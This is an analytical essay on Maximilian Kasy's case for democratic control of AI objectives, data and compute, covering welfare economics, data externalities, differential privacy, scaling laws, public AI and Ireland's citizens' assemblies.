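# Maximilian Kasy's proposals for democratic control of AI, data and compute

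## What problem does Kasy want democratic control to solve?

Maximilian Kasy is a professor of economics at the University of Oxford who works on machine learning and economic inequality. In his book *The Means of Prediction*, which the University of Chicago Press published in October 2025, he makes a case for democratic control of artificial intelligence. He argues that the people affected by an algorithm's decisions should have a say in the goal its designers set for it.

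Kasy calls the inputs needed to build AI the "means of prediction": data, compute (the chips, data centers and processing time that AI systems run on), technical expertise and energy. He explained in an interview with the Stone Center (2025), an inequality research center in New York, that the phrase plays on Marx's "means of production."

Kasy reached the argument in stages, starting with a two-part essay on the politics of machine learning for Phenomenal World in 2019. In 2020 he and Rediet Abebe circulated a paper on fairness and power in algorithmic decisions. The two then replied to the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose essay *Redesigning AI* led a Boston Review forum in 2021. They argued that companies exist to make profits, so appeals to the ethics of their managers will change little, and pressure has to come from outside. Kasy restates this argument in a 2023 working paper, which the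 IZA Institute of Labor Economics reissued as *The Political Economy of AI* (2024).

In between, Kasy compared his view with Acemoglu's in a short set of slides, *Democratic control of the means of prediction* (2022). Acemoglu treats AI as a production technology that shifts wages and output, while Kasy treats it as automated decision-making and asks who defines the goal, who owns the data and who runs the computation. The slides count all three as means of prediction. The book no longer includes the goal among them, and instead explains who sets the goal by who controls the inputs. A research brief of January 2026, *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, repeats the argument and adds an analysis of how AI performance depends on data and compute.

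### The premises

In *The Means of Prediction* (2025), Kasy starts from a textbook definition, on which AI means building systems that make decisions automatically so as to maximize "some measurable reward." The reward, or objective, is a number, such as clicks on ads, loans repaid or games won.

In hiring, the number to be maximized is the firm's average profit per applicant. X is what the firm knows about an applicant, Y is what the applicant would add to profits before wages, and c is the wage. A hiring algorithm is a rule h(X) that equals 1 for "hire" and 0 for "reject," and the firm wants the rule that maximizes the average of h(X) · (Y − c). Nobody knows Y in advance, so the algorithm predicts it from past data and hires everyone whose predicted contribution at least covers the wage. The firm's objective does not include the applicants' own interests.

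On Kasy's account, language models also fit the definition. Their training rewards a weighted mix of predicting the next word correctly and producing answers that human raters score highly. The owner's values enter most openly through the ratings. In *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk* (2026), the philosopher Juncheng Tao objects that the framework suits predictive systems better than generative ones, and that what a system learns to do can drift from its stated objective.

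The rest of the argument runs as follows. People want different things, so whichever number an algorithm maximizes, some gain and others lose. Any verdict for society as a whole has to weigh those gains against those losses. Whoever controls the means of prediction picks the number. Firms that control them pick what is profitable, which need not be what is best for everybody else. (The 2024 paper numbers four premises, but the fourth, that only democratic control can resolve the social issues AI raises, is really the conclusion. The claims about control and profit do much of the work of getting there.)

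Much of Kasy's argument rests on the premise that firms mainly maximize profit, which he presents as a presumption shared by mainstream economists, left-wing theorists and neoliberals. If it holds, he argues, ethics inside firms is either cosmetic or a tool for avoiding lawsuits, boycotts and regulation. As he told the Stone Center, "good intentions alone won't save us." But several of his examples have nothing to do with profit. States, some of them with elected governments, use predictive policing, jail defendants before trial and select bombing targets. For these cases the argument has to rest on the book's broader claim that people with social power set AI's objectives. The complaint is then that existing democracy has too little control over such decisions, and a theory of the firm does little to support it.

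### Optimization errors and contested objectives

Kasy thinks the harms AI causes are usually not optimization errors, his term for cases where a system misses its target. Much technical writing on AI ethics treats them as such errors.

An AI system can cause trouble because its objective is badly measured or because other people object to the objective its owner chose. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the owner would want the fault repaired. Kasy gives clickbait on a social media feed as a typical case of bad measurement, since it raises clicks today at the expense of longer-term engagement. The company has every reason to fix this by rewarding long-term engagement instead. The repaired feed may then hold people's attention with political outrage, which the company has little reason to fix because attention sells advertising. The feed is meeting the objective its owner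 chose, so the dispute is over that choice. The book has parallel cases, including a screening tool that rejects job candidates who probably care for children or elderly relatives, and an insurer's pricing algorithm that keeps out people likely to fall chronically ill.

Outsiders cannot always tell from an AI system's output whether a harm comes from an engineering failure or from a conflict between the owner's interests and the public's. When Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, produced Nazi propaganda in 2025, Musk called it an engineering matter, saying the model had been too compliant with its users. The MIT economist David Autor, in his 2026 review of *The Means of Prediction*, treats the same episode as a conflict of interest. Kasy claims that such conflicts are "usually" the problem in the book excerpt that Literary Hub published as *The story of humans versus machines*. He supports the claim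 with well-chosen examples but offers no count of AI harms by cause.

He also concedes that changing who controls AI would leave one problem unsolved. Economists have long known that if a school pays teachers by test scores, they will teach to the test, because people put their effort into whatever their employer measures. An algorithm likewise optimizes only for what is in its objective, and the neglect of other consequences gets worse as the algorithm gets better at optimizing. A citizens' body that replaced the firm's objective with its own would face the same problem. Kasy advises that in such settings it may be best not to deploy a powerful optimizer at all.

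### Weighing gains against losses

To call a feed bad for society, one needs a way of adding up what it does to different people. Kasy takes his from welfare economics. Give each person *i* a number Vᵢ for how well that person is doing, and let a social welfare function F(V₁, …, Vₙ) combine the numbers into one judgment of how well society is doing. For a small change in policy or technology, the effect on society is then

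dF = Σ ωᵢ · dVᵢ

Here dVᵢ is the change in person *i*'s welfare. The welfare weight ωᵢ is the partial derivative of F with respect to Vᵢ, which is the rate at which F rises when that person's welfare rises slightly. Economists often measure dVᵢ in money, as the change in income that would have had the same effect on the person's welfare. The ratio of two people's weights is then how much an extra dollar for one counts relative to an extra dollar for the other.

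An invented example shows how much the weights matter. A scheduling algorithm earns a shop's owner an extra $100 a week by matching shifts to customer traffic, but the erratic hours cost each of 20 workers the equivalent of $4.

| Weight on the owner | Weight on each worker | Owner's part | Workers' part | dF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +100 | −80 | +20 |
| 1 | 1.5 | +100 | −120 | −20 |

The workers' losses outweigh the owner's gain if the workers' weight is above 1.25. Facts about the software can't determine whether the weight should be above or below that threshold. With equal weights, the gain is larger, and the owner could pay the workers $80 in compensation and keep $20, but an algorithm that maximizes the owner's gain gives the owner no reason to pay.

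Kasy also uses the formula in reverse, to infer from a society's actual choices the weights that would justify them. He takes these weights as a measure of social power. An owner who looks only at profit will adopt the scheduler however much the workers lose, unless the loss leads to resignations or a strike. Justifying this policy requires giving the workers a weight of zero.

The framework leaves open who counts (foreigners? future generations? animals?) and whether welfare means satisfied preferences, resources or real opportunities. Kasy acknowledges that it excludes some views. A libertarian who thinks any outcome of private property and voluntary exchange is just will not accept that the workers' $80 matters if the workers agreed to the job, so the rest of the argument will not persuade such a reader.

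Someone can accept the framework without accepting democratic control. The position paper *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy* (2025) starts from a similar complaint, that conventional machine learning has no proper notion of social benefit, and proposes a new learning framework in which researchers build welfare into the objective. Kasy would have to reply with the profit premise again, because a better objective is of little use if the people who control the machines have no reason to adopt it.

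### Two reasons for democracy

Kasy gives two reasons for handing the choice to the public, and they are worth keeping apart because they can fail separately.

One argument for democratic control is instrumental. People who pursue their own interests will choose objectives that serve them, so spreading control widely should bring objectives closer to social welfare. Evidence could count against this prediction. If a panel of users chose a feed's objectives, and those objectives left people worse off than a competent regulator's would have, there would be no instrumental case for the panel.

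The other reason is that self-government is valuable in itself. Kasy writes that people should be able to determine their own fate, and that in a society where everyone's life depends on everyone else's, they can do so only together. He adds that modern societies apply this idea to politics but not to the workplace, where the owners of capital decide. A panel that chose somewhat badly would still have the value of self-government in its favor, though Kasy does not discuss how bad its choices could be before they outweighed that value. This second argument is not specific to algorithms and would apply equally to a factory in 1950. Kasy draws it from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's work on economic democracy.

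### From "contested" to "those affected should decide"

Even if objectives are contested and firms choose them selfishly, it does not follow directly that the people affected should choose them. Tax rates are contested too, and legislatures set them. A government could tax advertising or ban certain uses of data without giving users any say over the feed. Kasy answers that a national ballot every four years does not give people enough of a voice, and in the 2024 paper he dismisses regulation that aims only to prevent the worst harms. Both points seem fair as objections to weak regulation, but they do not rule out a strong regulator answerable to an elected parliament.

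Johannes Himmelreich goes further in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), arguing that the general demand for more people to take part in more decisions about AI is wrong and rests on weak grounds. In *Don't Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues reply that eight common skeptical arguments are misconceived, though they accept that democratizing AI may well have drawbacks.

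A more specific problem is that a majority vote can conflict with welfare, because it ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. If the scheduling algorithm gained the owner $1,000 instead of $100, it would still lose a vote of the 21 people involved by 20 to 1. Yet the workers' losses would outweigh the owner's gain only if a worker's dollar counted more than 12.5 times as much as the owner's. Bargaining could resolve the conflict here, since the owner could offer every worker $10 and win unanimously. Kasy mentions a "social negotiation" over harms and benefits, but he does not describe how one would run.

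A further problem is that, with three or more options, no voting rule satisfies every condition one would reasonably want. This follows from Arrow's theorem, which Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* sets out. The problem applies to all democracy, not just Kasy's version, but it means that "let those affected decide" could describe several procedures that can give different answers.

Control should lie in particular with people whom the decisions affect "in important ways," according to the 2024 paper. For the scheduler, that might mean the workers and the owner, and perhaps the customers. For a feed that also influences elections, it could include people who have never opened the app. Kasy gives no rule for deciding who qualifies, and he says the book contains no detailed blueprint for the institutions, only closing thoughts on forms such as randomly selected councils.

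Autor, who admires the book, asks whether its arguments are about AI at all or about concentrated corporate power. Breakfast cereal makers also combine data, energy and expertise, but nobody calls for a political economy of cereal, because customers who dislike it can stop buying it. He thinks Kasy "does not fully address that question." Autor finds the best answer in the book's comparison with the enclosure movement, in which English landowners turned common fields into private property. Millions of people put writing, pictures and code on the internet without pay and without imagining that companies would one day train models on all of it. The material is still online, but that does little to help an illustrator or translator whom the resulting model displaces.

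This argument works well for large models trained on the whole internet. It works less well for the scheduler, or for a hiring tool that a firm trains on its own personnel records, and those are the everyday systems Kasy most wants people to notice. One of his other arguments covers them better. An algorithm applies what it learns from one person's records to other people, so individual refusal to share data protects nobody. Another is that automated decisions have an explicit objective. "Somebody must, quite literally, type into their computer" what counts as success, as the Literary Hub excerpt puts it. A company could disclose the number its software maximizes and the staff could argue about it, which is harder to do with a human manager's mixed and deniable motives.

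That second point makes AI unusually open to democratic control, but it doesn't show that the underlying wrong is unique to AI. If the owner of the shop drew up the same erratic schedule by hand, the workers would lose the same $4 each, and on Kasy's intrinsic argument they would have the same claim to a say. His case is therefore most defensible as a general argument about who should govern economic life, which he applies first to AI because its objective is written down and few actors control its inputs. The definition of AI gives readers who already reject workplace democracy little reason to change their minds, so the facts about data and compute would have to persuade them.

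## How would data and compute come under collective control?

Kasy argues in detail that groups, rather than individuals, should control data. In his account, the facts about data rule out the remedy most people would try first, giving each person control over their own records. For compute, he diagnoses the problem but offers much less of a plan.

### Why individual rights over data fall short

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, lets people withhold data about themselves or have companies delete it. Kasy reads it as granting individual property rights. This simplifies the GDPR, which also restricts some purely automated decisions. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier would go further and let people sell their data.

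If everybody holds such rights and companies respect them, a company can collect data only from people who see no reason to refuse, so it has to remove their reasons for refusing. Deleting names is not enough because, as Kasy points out, the last few films somebody streamed may identify them. Averages can identify people too, because the frequencies of enough genetic variants among the patients in a medical study can reveal who took part, and therefore who has the disease.

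Differential privacy is the computer scientists' answer. Let M be a randomized procedure that turns a database into a report, for example by publishing a count plus some random noise. Take two databases, X and X′, that differ only in whether they include one particular person. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible reports,

P(M(X) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) · P(M(X′) ∈ S)

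With ε = 0.1, the factor exp(ε) is about 1.105. If a particular report has a 20 percent chance of appearing when a patient's record is left out, including the record can raise that chance to at most 22.1 percent or lower it to no less than 18.1 percent. The bound holds whatever else the reader of the report knows. It loosens with repeated use, because two reports with guarantees ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined guarantee of only ε₁ + ε₂. That is why social scientists have argued over how to allocate the US census's "privacy budget."

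The bound limits what can happen to people because of their own participation, but it does not stop anyone from learning about people in general. Suppose an analyst predicts an outcome Y from public features X with the formula Ŷ = X · β. The coefficients β describe a pattern across thousands of people and hardly depend on any one of them, so the analyst can add enough noise to hide each person and still estimate β well. The analyst can then use the formula to predict Y for anyone whose features are visible, including people who never shared any data.

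Kasy's *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?* gives the example of job seekers. Employers would like to avoid candidates who will have to care for children or elderly relatives, so candidates don't mention their plans. A differentially private survey makes it safe for each candidate to answer. Employers can then use the results to predict care duties from the rest of an application and reject people who are likely to have them.

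Economists call this a data externality. Catherine Tucker (2017) listed "data spillovers" among the new privacy problems that AI creates. Kasy compares the externality to carbon emissions, where one person's emissions make no noticeable difference to that person but everyone's combined may be catastrophic. A person's right to withhold or sell their data gives them no say over how others use β.

He also argues that differential privacy can even leave data subjects worse off than no protection at all. Without protection, fear of exposure keeps them from sharing their data. The guarantee removes that fear but doesn't prevent the harm that sharing causes. He likens this to subsidizing carbon emissions to compensate people for climate change.

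This seems possible, but only if enough people would otherwise have withheld their data to keep the pattern hidden, which seems doubtful in many markets. Employers might need data from only a few thousand applicants who are willing to share it with or without differential privacy. In that case, the guarantee does no collective harm and still protects those applicants from exposure. But this also supports Kasy's broader argument, because it makes any one person's refusal even less effective.

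### When most data subjects gain

Kasy's other main example is health insurance, and some invented numbers illustrate a difficulty. An insurer that breaks even covers 1,000 people and cannot tell who is likely to fall ill, so it charges everyone the average cost of $950. It then offers each person $20 for their medical history, under differential privacy. Each person gains $20 by accepting, whatever the others do. Once everyone has accepted, the insurer can predict each customer's costs and set their price accordingly.

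| Group | People | Expected cost each | Premium before | Premium after | Change for each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 900 | $500 | $950 | $500 | gains $450 |
| High risk | 100 | $5,000 | $950 | $5,000 | loses $4,050 |

The high-risk group loses $405,000 in total, and the low-risk group gains exactly that. Prediction has moved money from people likely to be ill to people likely to be healthy. (If some of the 100 cannot pay $5,000 and go without insurance, there is a further loss that nobody gains from.)

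Kasy describes data externalities as a prisoner's dilemma in which "collectively everyone may be harmed." But in this example, nine in ten people are better off. If the 1,000 data subjects voted on whether to allow the predictions, and each considered only their own premium, the vote would be 900 to 100 in favor. The job seekers may be in a similar position, because if the number of vacancies is fixed, each future parent an employer rejects leaves a place for another candidate.

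Majority control works better when money goes from the group to someone outside it. Kasy's examples include shopping platforms that estimate the most each customer will pay and gig platforms that estimate the least each driver will accept. Some customers may get a lower price, but the platform aims to take what it can from all of them, so a majority has good reason to object.

An early vote might also save the insurance pool. People who don't know which group they belong to face a 90 percent chance of gaining $450 and a 10 percent chance of losing $4,050. The average gain is zero, so anyone who dislikes risk would turn the gamble down. But people know their age and family history, and many can guess how they should vote.

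Kasy's proposals for data governance offer the 100 high-risk people little protection. He wants a randomly selected citizens' council to make binding decisions. A panel of 20 would include two high-risk members on average, and about one panel in eight would have none. High-risk members might well persuade some of the others during deliberation. But Kasy gives them no veto, requires no supermajority and names no uses that a majority is barred from approving. He counts anti-discrimination law among the tools for redirecting AI. His welfare framework also allows a society to give extra weight to losses suffered by the sick, but a council would be free to ignore those weights.

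Ordinary legislation can protect such a minority more directly. The US Affordable Care Act bars health insurers from charging individual customers more because they are ill, no matter who holds the data or how accurate the predictions are.

### Groups as owners of data decisions

Kasy credits the case for collective governance to the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), she argues that data law focuses on the relation between a person and the company that collects their data, and neglects the relations among the many people the same data can be used to make inferences about. If the harm arises from these relations between people, a contract between one person and one company is the wrong way to address it.

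Kasy proposes that data subjects decide together which data to collect, which patterns to infer from them, and which decision systems to build on those patterns. They would decide case by case, at the level of a school board, a police department, a health care provider, an employer, or all the users of a platform. Interviewed for *Not Inevitable*, a podcast episode from Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, he points out that the same cancer predictions could help an insurer exclude people or help a doctor treat them early. A patients' council could permit the use for early treatment and forbid insurers from using the predictions to exclude people.

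This plan works better for decisions about use than for decisions about collection. A school board might refuse to give its pupils' records to a company that predicts who will drop out. The company can still learn the pattern from other districts, and that pattern will probably fit these pupils about as well. The district is then in the same position as the single person whose refusal protected nobody. But the district can still decline to run the software in its own schools, and no other district can undo that decision.

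Job applicants have no such fallback, because the employer chooses whether to run the screening tool. To protect them, a collective body would have to cover something like a whole labor market, and at that scale it would start to resemble a legislature or a national regulator.

When discussing who gets the vote, Kasy also treats "data subjects" and "stakeholders" as the same people. But a data externality affects others, such as next year's applicants, who may have contributed no data to the system that rejects them. His principle that affected people should decide would give them a vote, but a council of data subjects might not.

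Much of the material used to train language models has already been collected, so a decision about whether to collect it would come too late. The book's comparison with enclosure applies here. Speaking to the Stone Center, Kasy used Marx's term "primitive accumulation," the acquisition of capital by means outside the market, to describe how AI companies took in Wikipedia, academic papers and journalism.

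In the podcast he adds that owning an asset brings both income and control. A license fee could return some of the income to writers and artists, but the companies would still decide what the models are for. The analogy supports a claim to control as well, but Kasy does not explain how millions of scattered contributors would exercise it.

### Making it possible to leave

Individual rights have another weakness besides externalities. People may hate a platform's surveillance but stay because their friends are there. Kasy calls such platforms "artificial natural monopolies" because each becomes more useful as it grows, as a natural monopoly does, but the companies choose to block connections between platforms. By contrast, a customer of one phone company can call a customer of any other, so people can pick a provider without asking which one their friends use.

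Kasy proposes interoperability, meaning technical standards that let users of one service reach users of another. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest messaging services to connect with rivals that ask.

Interoperability fits a little awkwardly in a program for collective control, because Kasy writes that market-based mechanisms cannot align AI with society's goals, and interoperability works by making a market more competitive. It lets people leave a feed but gives them no vote on how the feed ranks posts. It also does nothing about data externalities, and might spread personal data across more companies. The best argument for it within his framework is probably that users who want a say over the feed can bargain with the company by credibly threatening to leave.

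### Why compute concentrates

Kasy explains the concentration of compute through scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to experiments to predict how a model's error falls as its developers spend more on it. In a well-known example from 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimated that

L(N, D) = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

L is the model's average error in predicting text. N is its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. A and B are constants. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, because language is partly unpredictable.

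Doubling the data cuts the last term by about 18 percent (2^−0.28 ≈ 0.82), and doubling the number of parameters cuts the middle term by about 21 percent. To halve both terms, a developer needs almost 8 times the parameters and 12 times the data. Training compute grows roughly with the product of the two, so it increases about 90-fold.

The formula is now outdated, and it covers only the stage of training in which models learn to predict text. But results like it persuaded companies that spending more would predictably improve performance. Kasy concludes that winning the race took massive amounts of data and compute, and that clever algorithms alone were not enough. He reports that by February 2026 OpenAI had raised $57.9 billion and spent much of it on compute, and that universities and other noncommercial groups could no longer compete.

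Diminishing returns do not produce monopoly by themselves. If anything, they help the runner-up, since a rival with half the data has a data term only 21 percent larger. The cost of entry, however, favors big companies. A developer has to pay for training before the first customer arrives, but can then serve the same model to millions of people. If customers mostly want the best model available, even a small lead may be worth a great deal.

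*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, contrasts the 1970s, when computers were becoming smaller and more widely distributed, with the present, when AI systems are moving into ever larger data centers. The few parties that can afford these data centers may capture all the economic value the AI systems create.

### Does scarce data limit the race?

In January 2026, Kasy called the availability of data the most fundamental constraint on further progress in AI. Companies had already used most of the text that existed. They were trying to get around the shortage in several ways, including lower-quality text, human annotation, math and coding problems with known solutions, and extra computation each time a user asks a question. Kasy wrote that these methods had brought improvements but would not overcome the limit.

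Language models' results over the rest of the year went against this forecast. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). OpenAI also reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that in October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991.

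In Kasy's account, Go programs overcame a shortage of data by playing against themselves once there was enough compute. A computer can check a mathematical proof much as it can score a game, so developers can also use compute to generate new training material in mathematics and coding.

They can't do the same for predictions about people, because simulated play can't show which patients will develop cancer or which borrowers will default. Kasy's example is genomics, where genes interact in so many ways that reliable prediction would require more genomes than there are living humans. So his limit probably still holds for hiring, lending, policing and insurance, the uses he most wants to bring under democratic control.

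The result still complicates Kasy's proposals, because wherever compute can substitute for human data, leverage shifts from people who withhold their data to the owners of chips.

### Who would control the data centers?

Kasy's principle covers compute as well as data. In the 2024 paper he calls for democratic control of "computational infrastructure." On the podcast he says there is no need to "go out today and nationalize" X and OpenAI, and that state control is not the ultimate goal. He lists competition law and technical standards among the legal tools, but gets little more specific than that. In the January 2026 brief he moves on from scaling laws to personal data and does not return to who should own data centers, how to share out time on the chips, or who would pay. It is also not obvious how his councils would help, since a council of employees has no control over a data center that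 serves thousands of workplaces.

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) supply some of the missing detail, using tools from the law of networks, platforms and utilities. One is structural separation, which would keep the owner of an essential input, such as cloud computing, from competing with the businesses that depend on it. They also discuss open-access rules, price regulation, and public options that would compete with private providers. These measures would limit what the owners of compute can do to their customers, but would not give the people affected by an algorithm a vote on its objective.

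Public funding goes further because it changes who owns the machines. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, propose taxing AI computation and building "Public AI," alternative systems under public control. The *Public AI White Paper* argues for public AI by analogy with highways, libraries and the BBC. Switzerland has a working example in Apertus, an openly available language model released in September 2025. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing center trained it on a public supercomputer.

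Public ownership removes the profit motive, but it doesn't determine who chooses the objective, as state-run predictive policing shows. Researchers designed Apertus, and a ministry might run the next such project. A public model would meet Kasy's standard only if its users or the wider public could also choose its objective.

A public developer would struggle to match OpenAI's spending, but a tool that ranks job applicants or predicts school dropouts doesn't need a frontier model. Kasy says that outside language modeling, data is usually the binding constraint. Cheap public compute would therefore do little to change who controls these tools. Employers can already afford the computing, and they have the personnel records and the right to decide, which applicants lack.

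American voters have used ballot measures to control compute more directly. On November 3, 2026, they decided 41 local measures on data centers in 10 states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The result fits the polling in Silver's *Why does everyone hate data centers?* (2026), which reports that about 70 percent of Americans oppose building data centers in their own community.

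In some ways these votes come closer to Kasy's ideal than anything in public AI, because the people who would live next to a data center made the decision through existing institutions. But they were deciding about a building, and opponents mostly cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, which affect neighbors. A feed that promotes outrage works the same way wherever its servers are, and most of the people who read it had no vote.

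Schneier and Sanders worry that the focus on data centers obscures the larger issue of AI companies' power. Refusals to allow new data centers could even add to that power if they make new computing capacity scarce and so raise the value of the data centers that the largest companies already own.

A town that can refuse a permit for a data center can also attach conditions to it, such as a share of the computing time for public use, or disclosure of what the systems running there optimize. Control over compute would then give the town some influence over the objectives of AI, which is what Kasy wants from such control. This would work only if many towns asked for similar terms, since otherwise the developer could build in the next county.

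## Who would decide what algorithms optimize, and how?

Kasy wants the law to make developers disclose what their systems optimize everywhere, not just in individual towns. He told the Stone Center in November 2025 that such laws could combine disclosure with co-determination. Anyone who runs an automated decision system would first have to disclose its objective, so Facebook, for example, might declare that it maximizes ad clicks. The people affected would then get a legal share in setting that objective.

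Kasy expects disclosure to be fairly easy and co-determination to be harder. On the Economics for Inclusive Prosperity podcast, he compares disclosure to financial reporting, which companies already do to a set standard, and he thinks disclosure could win broad political support.

But accounting rules define revenue and cost in detail, and auditors check the figures. Kasy proposes no such standard for objectives. An employer could truthfully report that its hiring tool maximizes profit per applicant, and applicants would learn almost nothing. They would learn more from how the employer measures an applicant's contribution to profit. If the measure is how long past employees stayed, the tool may reject people likely to leave to care for a child, although the stated objective doesn't mention children.

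### What lay people would have to understand

Kasy thinks ordinary people can make these decisions because they need to know only a few things about a system. In the 2024 paper he lists the objective, the actions the system can choose from, and possibly the data, and he considers the mechanics of the algorithm secondary. On the podcast he adds that people want different things from an explanation. Engineers want to know how a neural network turns its inputs into outputs, which is still an open research problem, while a rejected applicant wants to know why she was rejected. For democratic control, people need to know what the system optimizes and in whose interest, which is much easier to explain.

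According to Geyiktepe's summary of a talk at Harvard, Kasy used college admissions as an example. An admissions algorithm could be designed to maximize average test scores, promote social mobility or make up for historical injustices. People can have a view on which goal it should pursue without understanding neural networks.

Kasy's argument is open to Tao's objection that a system can drift from its stated objective. A model trained to predict exam results may rely on proxies that nobody could guess from its objective, and publishing the network's weights may not reveal them. A citizens' body could therefore approve a reasonable objective and end up with a system it would have rejected.

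The 2024 paper contains a partial answer, though Kasy offers it for a different purpose. He points out that it is easier to get answers to "what if" questions from a computer than from a human manager. Experts working for the citizens' body could resubmit a thousand job applications with a two-year career gap added and count how many acceptances turned into rejections. They would catch only the proxies they thought to test for. They would also need access to the running system, which a law requiring disclosure of the objective would not give them.

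### Councils, delegated votes and workplace rights

Kasy's most developed proposal is the citizens' council. In his essay on privacy, he describes a small, randomly chosen group that represents everyone whose data a system uses. Members receive pay, time and access to experts, and make binding decisions about the system's objectives and actions. He spoke more cautiously to the Stone Center, of "possibly binding decisions." The difference matters because the book criticizes forms of participation in which people are only consulted, and companies overrule them when the companies' interests are at stake.

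Suppose a food delivery platform has 10,000 couriers, and an algorithm decides who gets each order and how much to offer them. The platform discloses that the algorithm maximizes the customer's payment minus the courier's pay, and that it uses each courier's record of accepted and refused offers. From that record, the algorithm learns the lowest pay the courier will take. A council of 20 couriers could forbid this use of the data, or add couriers' hourly earnings to what the algorithm maximizes.

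Even this simple case leaves open how to draw the 20 names. Suppose 8,000 couriers work 5 hours a week and 2,000 work 40 hours. If every courier had the same chance, the full-timers would get about 4 seats. If the draw were weighted by hours, they would get about 13, because they do two-thirds of the work. Customers and restaurants might also want seats, because higher pay could raise delivery fees and reduce orders. Kasy's principle that control belongs to those affected in important ways seems to favor the full-timers.

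His other suggestion, liquid democracy, does not use a draw. Kasy's January 2026 brief describes a system in which everybody may vote on an issue or delegate their vote to anyone else, who may delegate it further. People can revoke the delegation at any time. A courier with no interest in pay formulas could delegate her vote to a colleague who has studied them.

Delegation can make a group less accurate when a vote is meant to pool people's judgment. If 11 people each have a 60 percent chance of independently judging a factual question correctly, their majority is right about 75 percent of the time. If ten of them delegate to an eleventh who is right 70 percent of the time, the group is right only 70 percent of the time. The economist Alessandra Casella and her colleagues tested this in two experiments and found that people delegated so often that their groups did worse than under ordinary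 majority voting. Those experiments concerned questions with a correct answer, while the disputes Kasy discusses are mostly about conflicting interests, where a trusted delegate may be more useful. But couriers would also have to judge facts, such as whether a pay floor would reduce the number of orders they get.

The 2024 paper proposes that workers have a say in what data their company collects and what its automated systems maximize. If a decision also affects people who work elsewhere, Kasy would have it made for the whole sector. That suits hiring tools, because applicants are not yet employees. It also reduces competitive pressure, because a delivery platform that raised pay alone might lose customers to its rivals.

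### What Ireland's assemblies achieved

Kasy's main modern precedent is Ireland. He told the Stone Center that 100 randomly selected people there spent a year hearing all sides on marriage equality, abortion and birth control, and recommended liberal reforms on all three.

This account treats two separate bodies as one. According to *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms*, the Constitutional Convention that considered same-sex marriage had 66 randomly selected citizens and 33 politicians. A later Citizens' Assembly of 99 citizens considered abortion. Birth control was not on either body's agenda.

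The Assembly had many of the features Kasy wants for his councils. According to SDG16+'s *A group of Irish citizens are brought together to consider important policy*, it reflected the country's age, gender, class and regional makeup, and met for about 12 weekends over 18 months. Experts briefed the members, the public could send submissions, and anyone could watch the meetings online.

The Convention backed marriage equality by 79 votes to 18, according to Towle's *Irish Constitutional Convention Votes to Recommend Referendum on Same-Sex Marriage* (2013). Even if every politician voted yes, more than two-thirds of the ordinary citizens must have done so too. Good Authority's *The Irish vote for marriage equality started at a constitutional convention* credits that vote with forcing the prime minister, Enda Kenny, to call a referendum he had resisted. Voters went on to approve reform on the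 two most contested issues, backing marriage equality with 62 percent of the vote in 2015 and the legalization of abortion in 2018.

Other recommendations did less well. On the same day in May 2015, voters rejected a lower minimum age for presidential candidates, which only 50 percent of the Convention had supported, according to politicalreform.ie's *Outcome of the Irish Constitutional Convention (as of May 27 2015)* (2015). Good Authority counted 40 recommendations from the Convention, five of which the government had accepted by then. That count probably understates the Convention's influence. By July 2018, parliament had carried out most of the Convention's 12 recommendations on parliamentary procedure without any formal response from the government, according to politicalreform.ie's *What happens after a citizens assembly* (2018). The government did reject the recommendations on economic,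 social and cultural rights.

The Citizens' Assembly states on its website that its recommendations are "advisory rather than binding" and that parliament keeps the authority to legislate. Doyle and Walsh, who had both advised the Assembly, stress in *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment* how much the take-up of recommendations depends on the support of the legislative majority.

Ireland is therefore good evidence that randomly selected citizens can work through a bitter moral dispute and reach a conclusion the wider public will accept, but it offers little evidence about councils with binding power over a company. Kenny's government could call a referendum without losing revenue, whereas a delivery platform that gave up control of its pay algorithm would lose money every week. A council that could only advise would depend on the company's goodwill, which would be unreliable if Kasy's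 premise about profit is right.

Capture by organized interests may also be a bigger problem for a company council. The Blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law noted that civil society groups, which had complained about having no special status in the Irish Convention, gained influence as it went on. Advocates of random selection hope to avoid this kind of politics. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* explains their argument that a large and diverse random group can pool its members' knowledge without the usual polarization. But 20 couriers are a small group, and the people who know most about the pay algorithm work for the platform, so the council would need money to hire its own experts.

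### Public input at AI companies

AI companies have run experiments of their own. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution," a list of principles for training a chatbot. Participants proposed 1,127 statements on an online platform and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic's researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, which overlapped by about half with the company's own. They trained one model on each. The model trained on the public's constitution did about as well as the other on language and math tests and showed less social bias on a standard benchmark.

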